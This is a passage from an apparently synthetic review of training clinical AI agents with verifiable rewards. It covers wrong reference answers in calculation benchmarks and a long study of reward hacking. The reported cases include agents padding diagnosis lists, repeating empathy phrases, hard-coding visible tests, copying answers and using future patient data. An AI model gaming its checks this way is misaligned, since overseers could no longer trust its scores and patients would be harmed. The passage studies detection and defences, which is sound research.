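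An agent's effect on doctors' decisions depends on which patients it misses and how doctors use it, as well as on its accuracy in the record system. Suppose 100 patients need potassium. Their doctors, working alone, would overlook 10 of them, and an agent with 90% accuracy would also overlook 10. If the two sets of missed patients are unrelated, doctors who use the agent as a second check will overlook about one. If the agent misses the same 10 patients as the doctors, perhaps because their laboratory results are hard to find, it brings no improvement. If the doctors stop checking because they trust the agent, they will still miss 10, possibly including some they would have caught before.

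Nearly all the evidence so far concerns correct work in record systems. These are Qiao and colleagues' results for agents that use the screen, as the percentage of tasks solved:

| Agent | MedAgentBench v1 | MedAgentBench v2 | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra (about a tenth of the tasks) | 100.0 | 86.7 | 10.0 |
| Best of the other models, on all tasks | 87.0 | 60.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 9.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
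| Qwen3.5-9B after GRPO | 13.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-6.1 Terra's 10% on PhysicianBench is one task out of ten, and the second row combines the best scores of different models, but the difference between the benchmarks is still clear. A typical MedAgentBench task is to find a patient's latest magnesium level. In one PhysicianBench task, the agent has to assess kidney function, choose an antibiotic and document that it is safe for a patient with a drug-resistant urinary infection who is about to have chemotherapy.

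PhysicianBench tasks have between six and seven checkpoints on average, and Qiao and colleagues count a task as solved only if the agent passes all of them. If the checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete 46% of the tasks, which matches the best result with tool calls. An agent can therefore be highly accurate on single steps and still fail most complete cases, so a score on lookups or single orders is weak evidence of how well it handles whole workflows.

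The software around a model can also change its score as much as training does. When Qiao and colleagues changed the program that managed Claude Sonnet 5.5's actions but kept the same screen controls, its success rate on 559 tasks rose from 55.3% to 64.6%. The 9B model's average gain from training on the external sources was about as large. If a hospital installs a trained agent in its own software, the agent's success rate could rise or fall by that much, apart from any effect of differences between patients.

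Other recent benchmarks suggest that finding information is easier for current models than using it. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which tests ten models on artificial patient histories, at least 74% of each model's five top-ranked pieces of evidence were relevant. Diagnosis scores, which give more weight to severe conditions, ranged from 0.29 to 0.73, and the best scores for summarizing records were near 0.5. MedAgentGym's training tasks are mostly of the easier kind. Record queries and updates make up about 69% of the full internal training set and just over half of the lighter version that Xu and colleagues used. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) adds a simulated patient who answers vaguely and a physician who leaves part of the request unstated. It concludes that even the strongest models are "far from reliable" as assistants and that their main weaknesses are interaction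 and coordination.

Neither these benchmarks nor the studies of agents trained on executable tasks measure what a clinician decides after seeing an agent's answer, or what happens to the patient. Xu and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues, and Mantravadi and colleagues all evaluated their trained agents on stored or simulated records. None of them reports a prospective test, in which the agent works on new patients' records while those patients are receiving care.

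Agents trained on stored records could make mistakes on live ones, which are still being filled in. By the time a database like MIMIC-III is released, every laboratory result and order from an admission is in its table. At the bedside, a blood sample may still be in the laboratory, and a nurse may have given a drug but not yet recorded it. An agent that has learned from complete tables to treat a missing row as "not given" could order a second dose. Researchers could look for such errors without risk to patients by running the agent on live records without carrying out the orders it proposes, and having clinicians review them afterward.

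## Is the reward sound when the task is a medical calculation?

The verifier for a medical calculation only compares the model's number with a stored one, so the reward is unreliable when the stored answer is wrong. Such errors can be common even though calculation looks like the easiest clinical task to check, with a published formula, inputs in the patient's note, and a single number as the answer. An audit of the best-known collection of these tasks flagged more than a quarter of its original test answers as wrong or impossible to compute. A model trained on the original answers agreed with physicians less often than an identical model trained on recomputed ones.

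### How MedCalc-Bench was made

MedAgentGym's calculation tasks come from *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which covers 55 calculators that are popular on MDCalc, a website many American doctors use. The dataset has 10,053 training tasks and 1,047 test tasks, and its patient notes come from published case reports.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reference answers were produced. GPT-3.5 matched each note with a calculator. GPT-4 then extracted the values the calculator needs, such as age, weight and creatinine, and a Python script specific to that calculator computed the answer. A reference answer can be wrong because the calculator does not suit the patient, GPT-4 misread the note, or the script applied the wrong rule.

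Scoring depends on the type of calculator. For equations, such as the Cockcroft-Gault formula, an answer passes if it is within 5% of the reference. For rule-based scores, which add up points (for example, one for high blood pressure and two for an age over 75), the answer must match exactly. Dates must also match exactly.

### What a 5% tolerance lets through

Take a man of 70 who weighs 60 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. His estimated creatinine clearance is

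$$\frac{(140 - 70) \times 60}{72 \times 1.2} = 48.6 \text{ mL/min}$$

and the 5% band runs from 46.2 to 51.0. Now suppose that a drug's instructions call for a lower dose below 50 mL/min. An answer of 50.5 earns the full reward, although it would lead to the higher dose. A small slip is enough to produce such an answer. An agent that misread the man's age as 67 would get 50.7.

The verifier needs some tolerance for rounding, and the clearance estimate is itself rough. Clinicians can't tell a clearance of 48.6 from one of 50.5 at the bedside, but the two values fall on opposite sides of the dosing cutoff. For tasks with a known cutoff, the verifier could also require the answer to fall on the same side as the reference.

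The choice between actual and ideal body weight matters more than the tolerance. If the man is 175 cm tall, a common rule for men (50 kg plus 2.3 kg for every inch above five feet) gives an ideal weight of 70.5 kg. Using that weight raises his clearance by 17% to 57.1, well above the cutoff.

MedCalc-Bench specifies in the question which weight the agent must use. This is the lower of the ideal and actual weights for a patient with a normal body mass index, an adjusted weight for an overweight patient, and the actual weight for an underweight one. By this rule the man's answer is 48.6. The instruction makes the task checkable, but a hospital with a different convention would have to state that convention in the prompt and test whether the trained agent follows it.

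### How many reference answers are wrong

Ye and colleagues audited the 1,047 test answers in three stages. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked each answer five times against the note, the extracted values and the scoring rule. At least four of the five runs found a clinically meaningful error in 279 tasks (26.6%), covering 40 of the 55 calculators.

In the second stage, the same model recalculated the answers from the note and question alone, with a Python interpreter and the option to reply "unknown". Its five runs agreed well enough to give a new answer for 887 tasks. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and the model labeled another 66 impossible to compute. Together they make up 27.3% of the test set. The two percentages are close, but both come from Gemini, so a rule it consistently misapplies would distort both.

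In the third stage, three physicians recalculated 50 of the cases with the largest disagreements, usually without seeing either answer. Their results agreed with the new answer in 37 cases (74%) and with the original in 10 (20%). If the originals were also wrong in 80% of the other flagged tasks, about 229 of the 1,047 answers would be wrong, or 22%. This estimate is rough because the physicians saw only the most extreme disagreements, one physician handled each case, and the 160 tasks without a stable new answer may contain many more errors. Ye and colleagues also cite a separate clinician review that recommended removing 10.3% of the test tasks.

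One of the flagged cases is a 58-year-old man with diabetes and dangerously acidic blood. The task is to calculate his albumin-corrected anion gap, which estimates the unmeasured acids in his blood. His sodium is 136, chloride 101 and bicarbonate 5, so his uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, far above normal. The correction adds 2.5 × (4.0 − albumin), but the note contains no albumin value. GPT-4 apparently took his hemoglobin of 17.1 for albumin, and the script returned 30 + 2.5 × (4.0 − 17.1) = −2.75. A verifier with this reference answer rewards an agent for reporting a negative gap in a patient whose gap is very high, and gives no reward to an agent that points out the missing albumin.

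Other errors are in the scripts. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reviewed all 55 with the help of several language models and reports more than 20 errors. The clearest is a typo in the script for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which estimates a patient's risk of death from chronic diseases. The script checks a field called "liver_diease", which doesn't exist, so patients with liver disease get no points for it.

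Some of his corrections are debatable. He replaces one liver score with a newer version, which changes the question as well as correcting the answer. In CURB-65, a pneumonia score, he moves the cutoff for blood urea nitrogen from above 19 to above 20 mg/dL. The original rule uses urea above 7 mmol/L, which converts to about 19.6 mg/dL, so a patient at exactly 20 mg/dL would lose a point that the original rule gives.

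For some tasks, no correction would produce a single right answer. The physicians in Ye and colleagues' study noted that many case reports cover weeks or months, but the question doesn't specify when to calculate the score. Official rules also change. To compare opioids, doctors convert a daily dose into an equivalent amount of morphine. A dose of 70 mg of methadone converts to 840 mg under older American guidance, which uses a factor of 12, and to 329 mg under current guidance, which uses 4.7.

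Khandekar's team has published revised versions since November 2025, and newer work has begun to use them. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses the corrected release as its main test because of the audits.

The audits also make MedAgentGym's calculation scores hard to interpret. Its 11,100 tasks match the size of the first release. If it uses the same reference answers, an agent that always gave the clinically right answer would score roughly 75%. Xu and colleagues' 14B model reached 95.81%, so in that case it must have matched most of the wrong reference answers too. Even untrained GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.36%, while four frontier models that Ye and colleagues tested with search and code matched only 62.5% to 69.4% of the original answers. Xu and colleagues may have used different reference answers, a looser check or a prompt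 with more information. Grading their agents' outputs against corrected answers would show how much of the score is clinical accuracy.

### What wrong answers do to training

Ye and colleagues tested the effect directly by training two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, with GRPO. Both runs used the same 4,593 tasks, task order, and settings. One run rewarded answers that matched the original ones, and the other rewarded answers that matched Gemini's recomputed ones. The reward was 0.1 for a readable answer plus 0.9 for a number within tolerance. The models reasoned in text and did not run code.

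| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on recomputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with a physician's answer | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases with Gemini's answer | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies scored 28% on the physicians' cases before training, and only the reference answers differed between the runs, so the 13.5-point difference after training is good evidence that reference answers matter. The size of the difference is less certain, because it amounts to about seven of the 50 cases, and Ye and colleagues selected those 50 because the two sets of answers disagreed on them. The published interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points seems to reflect variation between saved versions of the two models. If so, it leaves out the uncertainty from using only 50 cases and one training run per copy.

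The larger test favors the second copy, since Gemini produced both its training answers and the test answers. Much of the gap may also come from knowing when to abstain, which is a valuable skill but a different one from calculating well. For 66 of the 887 cases, the recomputed answer is "unknown", a reply that never earns a reward under the original answers. If one copy learned to abstain on all of these cases and the other on none, that would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points.

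The second copy led by only 0.2 to 1.9 points on two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, and by 0.2 to 1.0 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Ye and colleagues expected a smaller effect outside the training data. But the revised versions also test medical calculation, so the second copy's lead on them should have been larger if it had become much better at calculation in general.

A wrong reference answer does more harm when the error follows a pattern, as with the typing mistake in the Charlson index script. A 55-year-old with uncomplicated diabetes and mild liver disease should get 3 points, one for each disease and one for age, but the faulty script gives 2. If an agent answers 3, 3, 3 and 2 in four attempts, standard GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of −0.58 and the attempt that left out liver disease +1.73. Each later patient with liver disease pushes the agent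 in the same direction. Leaving out liver disease soon becomes the most reliable way to earn the reward, and the agent will do it with patients it has never seen.

Random errors have no such direction. Let *b* be the chance that a correct answer fails and *a* the chance that a given wrong answer passes. The expected benefit of answering correctly is

$$(1 - b) - a$$

If 27% of the reference answers are wrong in unpredictable ways, *b* is 0.27 and *a* is close to 0, so a correct answer still earns about 0.73 more reward on average than a wrong one. Training still favors correct answers, but learning is slower because usually no attempt passes on the affected tasks, and the model learns nothing from them. For patients with liver disease, *b* is 1, and *a* is also 1 for the answer that omits the liver points, so a correct answer earns 1 less than that wrong one. More training data reduces the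 effect of random errors but strengthens the effect of systematic errors like this one.

Some errors in the original MedCalc-Bench answers, such as mistaking hemoglobin for albumin, are probably close to random, while the script errors are systematic. The experiment compares training on the full set of original answers with training on the full set of recomputed ones, so it can't separate the effects of the two kinds of error. Training a third copy of the model on the recomputed answers, with as many random errors added as there are errors in the original set, would separate them.

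### MedCalc-Env pays only for the final number

A developer can avoid misread notes by making up the patient's data. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this for 709 calculation tasks (629 formulas and 80 point scores). Its training environment, MedCalc-Env, picks a calculator at random, draws each input from a permitted range and computes the answer from those values. The agent gets a short list such as "Serum creatinine 4.42 mg/dL, age 67, female". Some prompts include the formula, and others require the agent to recall it.

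The reward is 1 if the final number matches and 0 otherwise. Mao and colleagues describe a 1% tolerance for formulas. For the 70-year-old man, that would accept answers from 48.1 to 49.1, all on the correct side of 50. However, the code in their appendix compares the two answers as text, so 48.60 would not match 48.6.

They trained two Qwen2.5 models with DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups with identical results, on 10,000 generated cases. (The 7B model's training also included 17,000 mathematics problems.) These are the scores before and after training, in percent:

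| Model | Their own test set | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13.1 → 15.6 | 9.7 → 11.5 |
| 32B | 25.4 → 40.8 | 21.5 → 20.0 |

The larger model gained 15.4 points on generated cases and lost 1.5 on real notes. Mao and colleagues claim the best published performance on both tests, but in their own results an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scores 24.5% on MedCalc-Bench. One reason for the poor transfer may be that the training prompts are in Chinese and MedCalc-Bench is in English. Another is that the generated cases don't require the agent to search through long notes, for example to find a creatinine value or decide which of three admissions it belongs to.

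That omission matters because an agent can look formulas up. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the calculator's rules to the prompt, an untrained GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench. He concludes that the benchmark mostly tests whether a model remembers formulas and does arithmetic precisely. If an agent can run a validated calculator, the main skill it still has to learn is extracting the right values from the note, which MedCalc-Env doesn't train.

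Generated patients can also have impossible values. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the patient's blood sodium is 1,793.74 mEq/L, when a normal value is around 140. The model applied the formula for serum osmolality (the concentration of dissolved particles) and answered 3,607.4. The arithmetic is right, so an exact check would reward it. A doctor would assume the sodium was a typing error and ask for the correct value, but an agent that did the same would get a reward of 0.

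### MedCalc-R1 adds a judge and a reward for closeness

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCALC-R1*, argue that a pass-or-fail tolerance rewards lucky approximations and says nothing about the method. Their agent has to write out the formula, then its reasoning, then the answer. The reward has three parts with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{formula}} + R_{\text{answer}}$$

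The format part covers the required structure. For the formula part, a judge model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, decides whether the formula is valid for the task and gives +1 or −1. The answer part combines a hard limit with a soft reward for closeness:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \begin{cases} +2 & \text{inside the tolerance} \\ -3 & \text{outside it} \end{cases} \; + \; e^{-|v - v^{*}|/\tau}$$

where *v* is the agent's answer, *v*\* is the reference answer and τ is 1. The soft part is 1 for an exact match and falls toward 0 as the distance grows.

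The table applies both designs to the 70-year-old man, whose reference answer is 48.6. It leaves out the format reward and assumes the benchmark's 5% limits for MedCalc-R1, as in Wang and colleagues' worked cases. (An appendix gives a tolerance of 1.0 without a unit. If that means 1 mL/min, an answer of 50.5 falls outside.)

| Answer | Judge's verdict on the formula | MedCalc-Env, 1% tolerance | MedCalc-R1 |
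|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6 | valid | 1 | 4.0 |
| 50.5 | valid | 0 | 3.15 |
| 48.6 | invalid | 1 | 2.0 |
| 57.1 | valid | 0 | −2.0 |
| 57.1 | invalid | 0 | −4.0 |

MedCalc-R1 gives different rewards to attempts that MedCalc-Env scores the same. If every attempt in a group gets the number wrong, MedCalc-Env gives them all 0 and the agent learns nothing, while MedCalc-R1 still gives a higher reward to those with a valid formula. If every attempt is within tolerance, the soft part of MedCalc-R1's reward is highest for the attempt closest to the correct number.

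Wang and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models with SFT on MedCalc-Bench, then with GRPO, using five attempts per task. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 12.49% to 40.65% after SFT and to 51.34% after GRPO. The 1.5B model went from 4.82% to 33.68% and then 42.36%. (Krohn-Grimberghe credits this method with 73.95%, but in Wang and colleagues' results that score belongs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model they included for comparison.)

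The 3B model improved unevenly. On drug-dose conversions, it rose from 17.5% after SFT to 87.5%, though the test set has only 40 of these tasks, from two calculators. On severity scores, it ended at 8.75%, below the 16.25% it scored before any training.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed to the 3B model's accuracy:

| Reward used | Equations | Rule-based scores | All tasks |
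|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.12 | 35.96 | 51.34 |
| Without the judge | 53.52 | 35.17 | 46.85 |
| Without the hard and soft answer reward | 54.87 | 31.23 | 46.28 |
| Without either | 43.02 | 33.60 | 39.60 |

Either part alone brings most of the gain, and GRPO with neither part left the model about where it was after SFT. Wang and colleagues write that the judge's reward alone does worse than neither part, but in their results this is true only for rule-based scores. For equations, the judge's reward alone adds almost 12 points.

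The closeness reward depends on the unit of measurement, a flaw that does not show up in the averages. For a body surface area of 1.8 m², an answer 10% too high still earns 0.84 of the soft part. For a dose of 500 mg, an answer 1% too high earns less than 0.01. Dividing the distance by the reference value would fix this.

### What the judge can get wrong

The judge checks the formula, but not the values entered or the arithmetic. In the anion gap case, an agent could write the right formula, use the hemoglobin value in place of albumin, and still receive the full reward.

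Wang and colleagues report a milder case. Their trained model calculates the creatinine clearance of a 59-year-old woman who weighs 44 kg and is 154.2 cm tall, but gives her BMI as 18.718 instead of 18.50. The rule for which weight to use changes at 18.5, the usual cutoff for being underweight, so she is just inside the normal range. Her actual weight applies either way, and the final answer of 10.0 is correct. For another patient, the same error could lead the model to use the wrong weight.

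The judge may also be wrong about the formula. It works from memory and comes from the same model family as the agent, so the two may make the same mistakes. It may reject a valid older version of a formula, or accept a new version when the reference answer uses the old one. Wang and colleagues tried judges of three sizes and found that a 32B judge led to lower accuracy on equations than a 14B one. They attribute this to excessive strictness. Another possible explanation is that the larger judge correctly rejected formulas that the reference answers depend on. Comparing a sample of its verdicts with clinicians' verdicts would help decide between these explanations.

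Even a perfect judge couldn't make up for a wrong reference answer, because the answer part of the reward outweighs the formula part. Krohn-Grimberghe reports that the script for CKD-EPI, another estimate of kidney function, used a constant of 0.7 for men instead of the published 0.9. For the 70-year-old man, the published equation gives 65 and the faulty one gives 48. If 48 is the reference answer, an agent that uses the right equation gets +1 from the judge and −3 for its answer, a total of −2. An agent that uses the faulty equation gets −1 from the judge and +3 for matching exactly, a total of +2, so training teaches the faulty equation.

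Krohn-Grimberghe proposes scoring the extracted values separately from the final result. As a reward, this would catch an agent that mistook hemoglobin for albumin, and it would make mistakes in the scripts easier to trace. But it would need new reference values, because the ones stored with MedCalc-Bench are GPT-4's extractions, including the albumin of 17.1.

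## How can an agent earn more reward without better medicine?

An agent can earn more reward without getting better at medicine when the check accepts outputs that lack the quality it was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen even if every reference answer is right. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines reward hacking as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work.

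Suppose the right answer to the potassium question is 41. An agent that finds this number in a leftover answer file and submits a program that only prints 41 has hacked the reward. An agent that forgets a date condition and submits 57 has made a mistake and earns no reward. Many stored answers in MedCalc-Bench were wrong, and correcting them solves that problem, but it would not prevent this hack, because 41 is already the correct answer.

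Training can turn a mistake into a reward hack even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. For example, an agent may write a program that counts rows instead of patients and passes by luck. The reward then makes such programs more likely, and the agent can learn a habit that raises its score but fails in a hospital.

### Right answers without the required reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied two forms of reward hacking in models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. The model has to write its reasoning in one marked block and its chosen letter in another. Sometimes it put only the answer in the reasoning block. For a question about a man with itchy, watery eyes, that block held a single sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment. Other times it wrote its reasoning outside the block.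 Both behaviors had already appeared in Med-RLVR.

Tarek and Beheshti subtract a penalty for each:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

*R*<sub>binary</sub> is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The definition gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, which is what a successful hack produces.

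*P*<sub>answer</sub> penalizes a reasoning block that closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". A program measures the block's similarity to each phrase, and if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. *P*<sub>structural</sub> is a fixed penalty for writing more than a set number of words before the reasoning block.

Suppose a right answer still earns 1 before penalties, and its reasoning block has a similarity of 0.7. The total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer gets 0. Skipping the reasoning is therefore still worthwhile if the model can often pick the right letter without it.

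Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from MedQA. They tested the models on 200 more MedQA questions and on 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, which they had not used in training. Each cell shows two percentages, first accuracy and then the share of responses that broke the format rules.

| Model and test | Untrained | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
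|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MedQA | 10 / 60 | 34 / 23 | 40 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU-Pro | 12 / 57 | 19 / 45 | 19 / 20 |
| Llama 3.2, MedQA | 41 / 3 | 41 / 11 | 42 / 6 |
| Llama 3.2, MMLU-Pro | 18 / 30 | 20 / 32 | 15 / 36 |

The penalties clearly improved Qwen's formatting, but its rise in accuracy from 34% to 40% is a difference of only 12 questions and could be chance. Untrained Qwen scored 10% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%, so many of its failures were probably unreadable answers.

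The results for Llama are much weaker. The untrained model broke the rules least often on MedQA, and on MMLU-Pro the version trained with penalties had the lowest accuracy and broke the rules most often. Tarek and Beheshti suggest that MMLU-Pro requires broader knowledge, which could explain the lower accuracy but not why the model broke the format more often.

In a separate comparison with varying thresholds, the penalties reduced violations from 13% of responses to 2%. Nearly all of the violations were structural. At most 1% of responses revealed the answer early even without the penalties, so this comparison barely tests *P*<sub>answer</sub>.

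### Does a required format make the reasoning sounder?

A required format makes reasoning easier to inspect, because a doctor can check a written argument but not a bare answer letter. Tarek and Beheshti's results don't show that the format makes the reasoning sounder. Their penalties depend on where the words are and whether they resemble certain phrases. They also measured violations with the same kind of detector that set the penalties, so a lower violation rate shows only that the model learned not to trigger the detector. A model could probably avoid *P*<sub>answer</sub> by restating the patient's symptoms before naming the drug, though they don't report seeing this.

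A response can be rated compliant even when it is medically wrong. In one of their printed responses, the model diagnoses salicylate poisoning although the patient's blood salicylate level is normal, and it recommends ethanol as treatment. It also gives its answer before its reasoning. MedGemma, one of two judge models, still rated the response compliant overall.

The other evaluations don't settle the question either. The two judges' scores for reasoning quality were barely correlated (0.055). Fifteen people without clinical training preferred the trained Llama model's response in 74 of 150 comparisons and the untrained model's in 25, and chose "both" or "neither" in the rest. Because the comparison was with an untrained model, it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

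A better test would change a decisive fact. If the man's eyes had a thick yellow discharge instead of itching, an antibiotic ointment would become the more likely answer. A model that describes the discharge correctly and still chooses the allergy drops isn't using its written reasoning to choose.

### Long lists and vague diagnoses

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) encountered a hack with more obvious clinical consequences. Their model reads a patient's history and a description of a tissue sample, then submits a ranked list of up to ten possible diagnoses, with tests to tell them apart. After receiving the test results, it names a final diagnosis. A larger judge model compares the diagnoses with the true one.

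During development, the model learned to add rare diseases to every case because one of them would occasionally be correct. Some of these diseases were impossible for the patient's sex. The model also learned to name categories so broad that the judge accepted them as a match for many diseases.

The main part of the reward depends on where the correct diagnosis appears. If it is at position *i* in a list of *n*, the model gets

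$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and it gets 0 if the correct diagnosis is missing. Hua and colleagues set τ at 0.8 for the first list and at 1.5 once test results are available. The formula gives these rewards:

| Position of the correct diagnosis | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only entry | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First of three | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| First of ten | 0.71 | 0.49 |
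| Fifth of five | 0.005 | 0.035 |

Shorter lists earn more, but lengthening the first list from three entries to ten lowers the reward by only 0.02. A lucky guess at the bottom of a list earns almost nothing, but GRPO can still reinforce it strongly. If only one attempt in a group of four includes the correct diagnosis, and the rest of the reward is the same for all four, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the diagnosis is the last of five entries or the only one.

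The complete reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = R_d + R_e - 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{hack}}$$

where *R*<sub>e</sub> includes a bonus of 0.1 for tests that can distinguish the listed diagnoses, and the last term applies when the judge detects a hack. A response with format errors gets −0.5 for each error instead.

**Conflict detection**, one of the judge's two methods for detecting hacks, looks for diseases that don't exist or that clearly contradict the true diagnosis, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer. Even one such entry makes the judge report no match, so a list that would have earned 0.71 gets −0.3 before any bonus for tests. A rare disease that is merely unlikely can still pass.

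The other method, which Hua and colleagues call **differential-as-mirror**, checks a proposed diagnosis against similar diseases that, according to the case report, the doctors ruled out. If the diagnosis matches most of them, it is too vague. In an invented example, the patient has Kaposi sarcoma and the doctors ruled out angiosarcoma and hemangioma. The judge rejects "vascular tumor" because it fits all three, whereas "Kaposi sarcoma" fits only the true diagnosis. The method needs a list of ruled-out diseases, and only 384 of the 959 training cases had one.

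Hua and colleagues don't report how much either method reduced hacking, but they did compare versions of *R*<sub>d</sub>. With a reward of 1 for including the correct diagnosis anywhere, the model listed 9.56 diagnoses on average, close to the limit of ten. With the ranked reward, it listed 7.39. The share of first lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 62.4% to 64.8%, and final accuracy rose from 31.4% to 38.2%. This is good evidence that the ranked reward discourages padding, but it doesn't separate out the effect of the penalty. Training one model without the penalty and counting impossible and vague entries would measure that effect.

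The reported accuracy may also count some vague answers as correct, because the final evaluation prompt allows a "close approximation" and uses neither detection method. A human expert who reviewed 50 cases gave similar scores, 68% for first lists and 34% for final diagnoses, which gives the reported accuracy some support.

The trained model still pads its lists of diagnoses. In one published case, the true diagnosis was Kaposi sarcoma of the eyelid. Eight of the ten entries on the model's first list began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is a benign fat tumor that doesn't spread. Kaposi sarcoma wasn't on that list, but the model reached it after seeing positive tests for the associated virus.

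Scores for bedside manner can have the same problem. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trained a model to interview patients, reports that early in training the model repeated empathetic statements to raise its empathy score while giving little information. Its developers gave medical accuracy more weight, added penalties that override good scores elsewhere, and reviewed conversations by hand.

### Shortcuts in code

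An agent that writes code has more ways to take shortcuts, because it can open files and write any program that runs. Researchers have seen many such shortcuts in ordinary software engineering. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents that copied a published solution to the bug they were supposed to fix, or adapted their code to tests they could see. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every model it tested tried to find answers to hard problems instead of working them out. It argues that the models learned to do this in training environments that leak answers. This is plausible, but tests of finished models can't show how they learned it.

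**Fitting visible tests** is a possible hack in bioinformatics tasks. Suppose an agent has to write a reverse-complement function and can see that the tests use GAATTC and AACG. It could hard-code the correct outputs for those two sequences. The function would pass both tests and fail on nearly every real sequence.

An agent can earn reward by **returning a common value** when one answer is usually right. The program that predicts survival for everyone does this, and Mantravadi and colleagues found that an agent could pass many MedAgentBench tasks by doing nothing.

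**Using information from the future** is a hack observed in clinical modeling. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents build models that predict whether a patient will die in the hospital. Stored records include facts that nobody knows at the time of prediction, such as the length of the stay and the procedures performed during it. Agents chose these variables because they improved the score.

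In September 2026, Bao and colleagues ran agents based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra on artificial hospital records. When asked only for the highest score, both agents used information recorded after admission in all ten runs. When told to predict at admission and use nothing recorded afterward, neither agent used later information in any of ten runs, although ten runs are too few to rule out a true rate of use as high as about 31%. In a smaller test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the later information even without the instruction.

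A simple program without a language model made the same bad choices when it added whichever variables raised the score most, so the scoring rule alone can cause the problem. Bao and colleagues distinguish following an incomplete objective from breaking an explicit instruction, and most of their recent evidence concerns incomplete objectives. They tested existing models without training them, but training on the same score would reinforce the same choices.

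The same pattern appeared in real records from 430,731 admissions in MIMIC-IV, where the task was to predict death from the first 24 hours of data. Later information raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but the AUPRC by 0.38. The AUROC is the chance that a patient who died received a higher predicted risk than one who survived, while the AUPRC reflects how many of the patients flagged as high-risk died. Someone who looked only at the AUROC could easily miss the problem.

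The same hack is possible in MedAgentGym's length-of-stay task. If the hourly laboratory values continue past the third day, a program can identify patients who stayed longer than three days by checking who has values on day four. Such a program would be useless for planning beds on day one because those values wouldn't exist yet.

Agents also exploit overlaps between training and test data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted such overlaps in artificial data tables with no medical content. In one task, several rows came from the same source, much as several admissions can belong to one patient. An agent could predict a row's outcome by averaging the outcomes of other rows from that source, but this doesn't work for a new source.

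Across three tasks and seven agents, judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The definition included ordinary optimization that happened to exploit a shortcut, so some of these runs may have been honest mistakes. However, in runs that both judges called reward hacking, six of the seven agents usually showed that they had noticed the shortcut.

A warning that named leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources among the invalid shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. Bao and colleagues' instruction had a much larger effect, but the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show why. Ambiguous tasks may make reward hacking more common. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more of it on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, but only nine of its problems were ambiguous.

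### Hidden tests, altered cases and audits

A *hidden test* uses data or inputs that the agent never sees. In *BAITBENCH*'s classification task, runs judged to be reward hacking had a median accuracy 25 points lower on hidden data than on the visible test. For other runs, the gap was half a point. Hidden tests would also expose the function that memorized two DNA sequences.

Tests on hidden data don't catch every shortcut, because hidden data can contain the same flaw as the visible data. If the table includes length of stay for hidden patients too, a model that uses it will still score well. On Bao and colleagues' artificial records, one such model had an AUPRC of 0.45 on patients set aside for the final test. After they removed the later information and refitted the model, its AUPRC fell to 0.27.

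*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) notes that checking only the final action can reward a procedure that would fail if the case changed. Developers can look for this flaw by altering the case and checking whether the result changes as it should. For a prediction task, they can delete everything recorded after the prediction time. For a list of diagnoses, they can change the patient's sex and check whether impossible entries disappear.

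A verifier can also check where each variable comes from. Bao and colleagues mark variable *j* as available if it was recorded by the prediction time:

$$A_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \le t_{\text{pred}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

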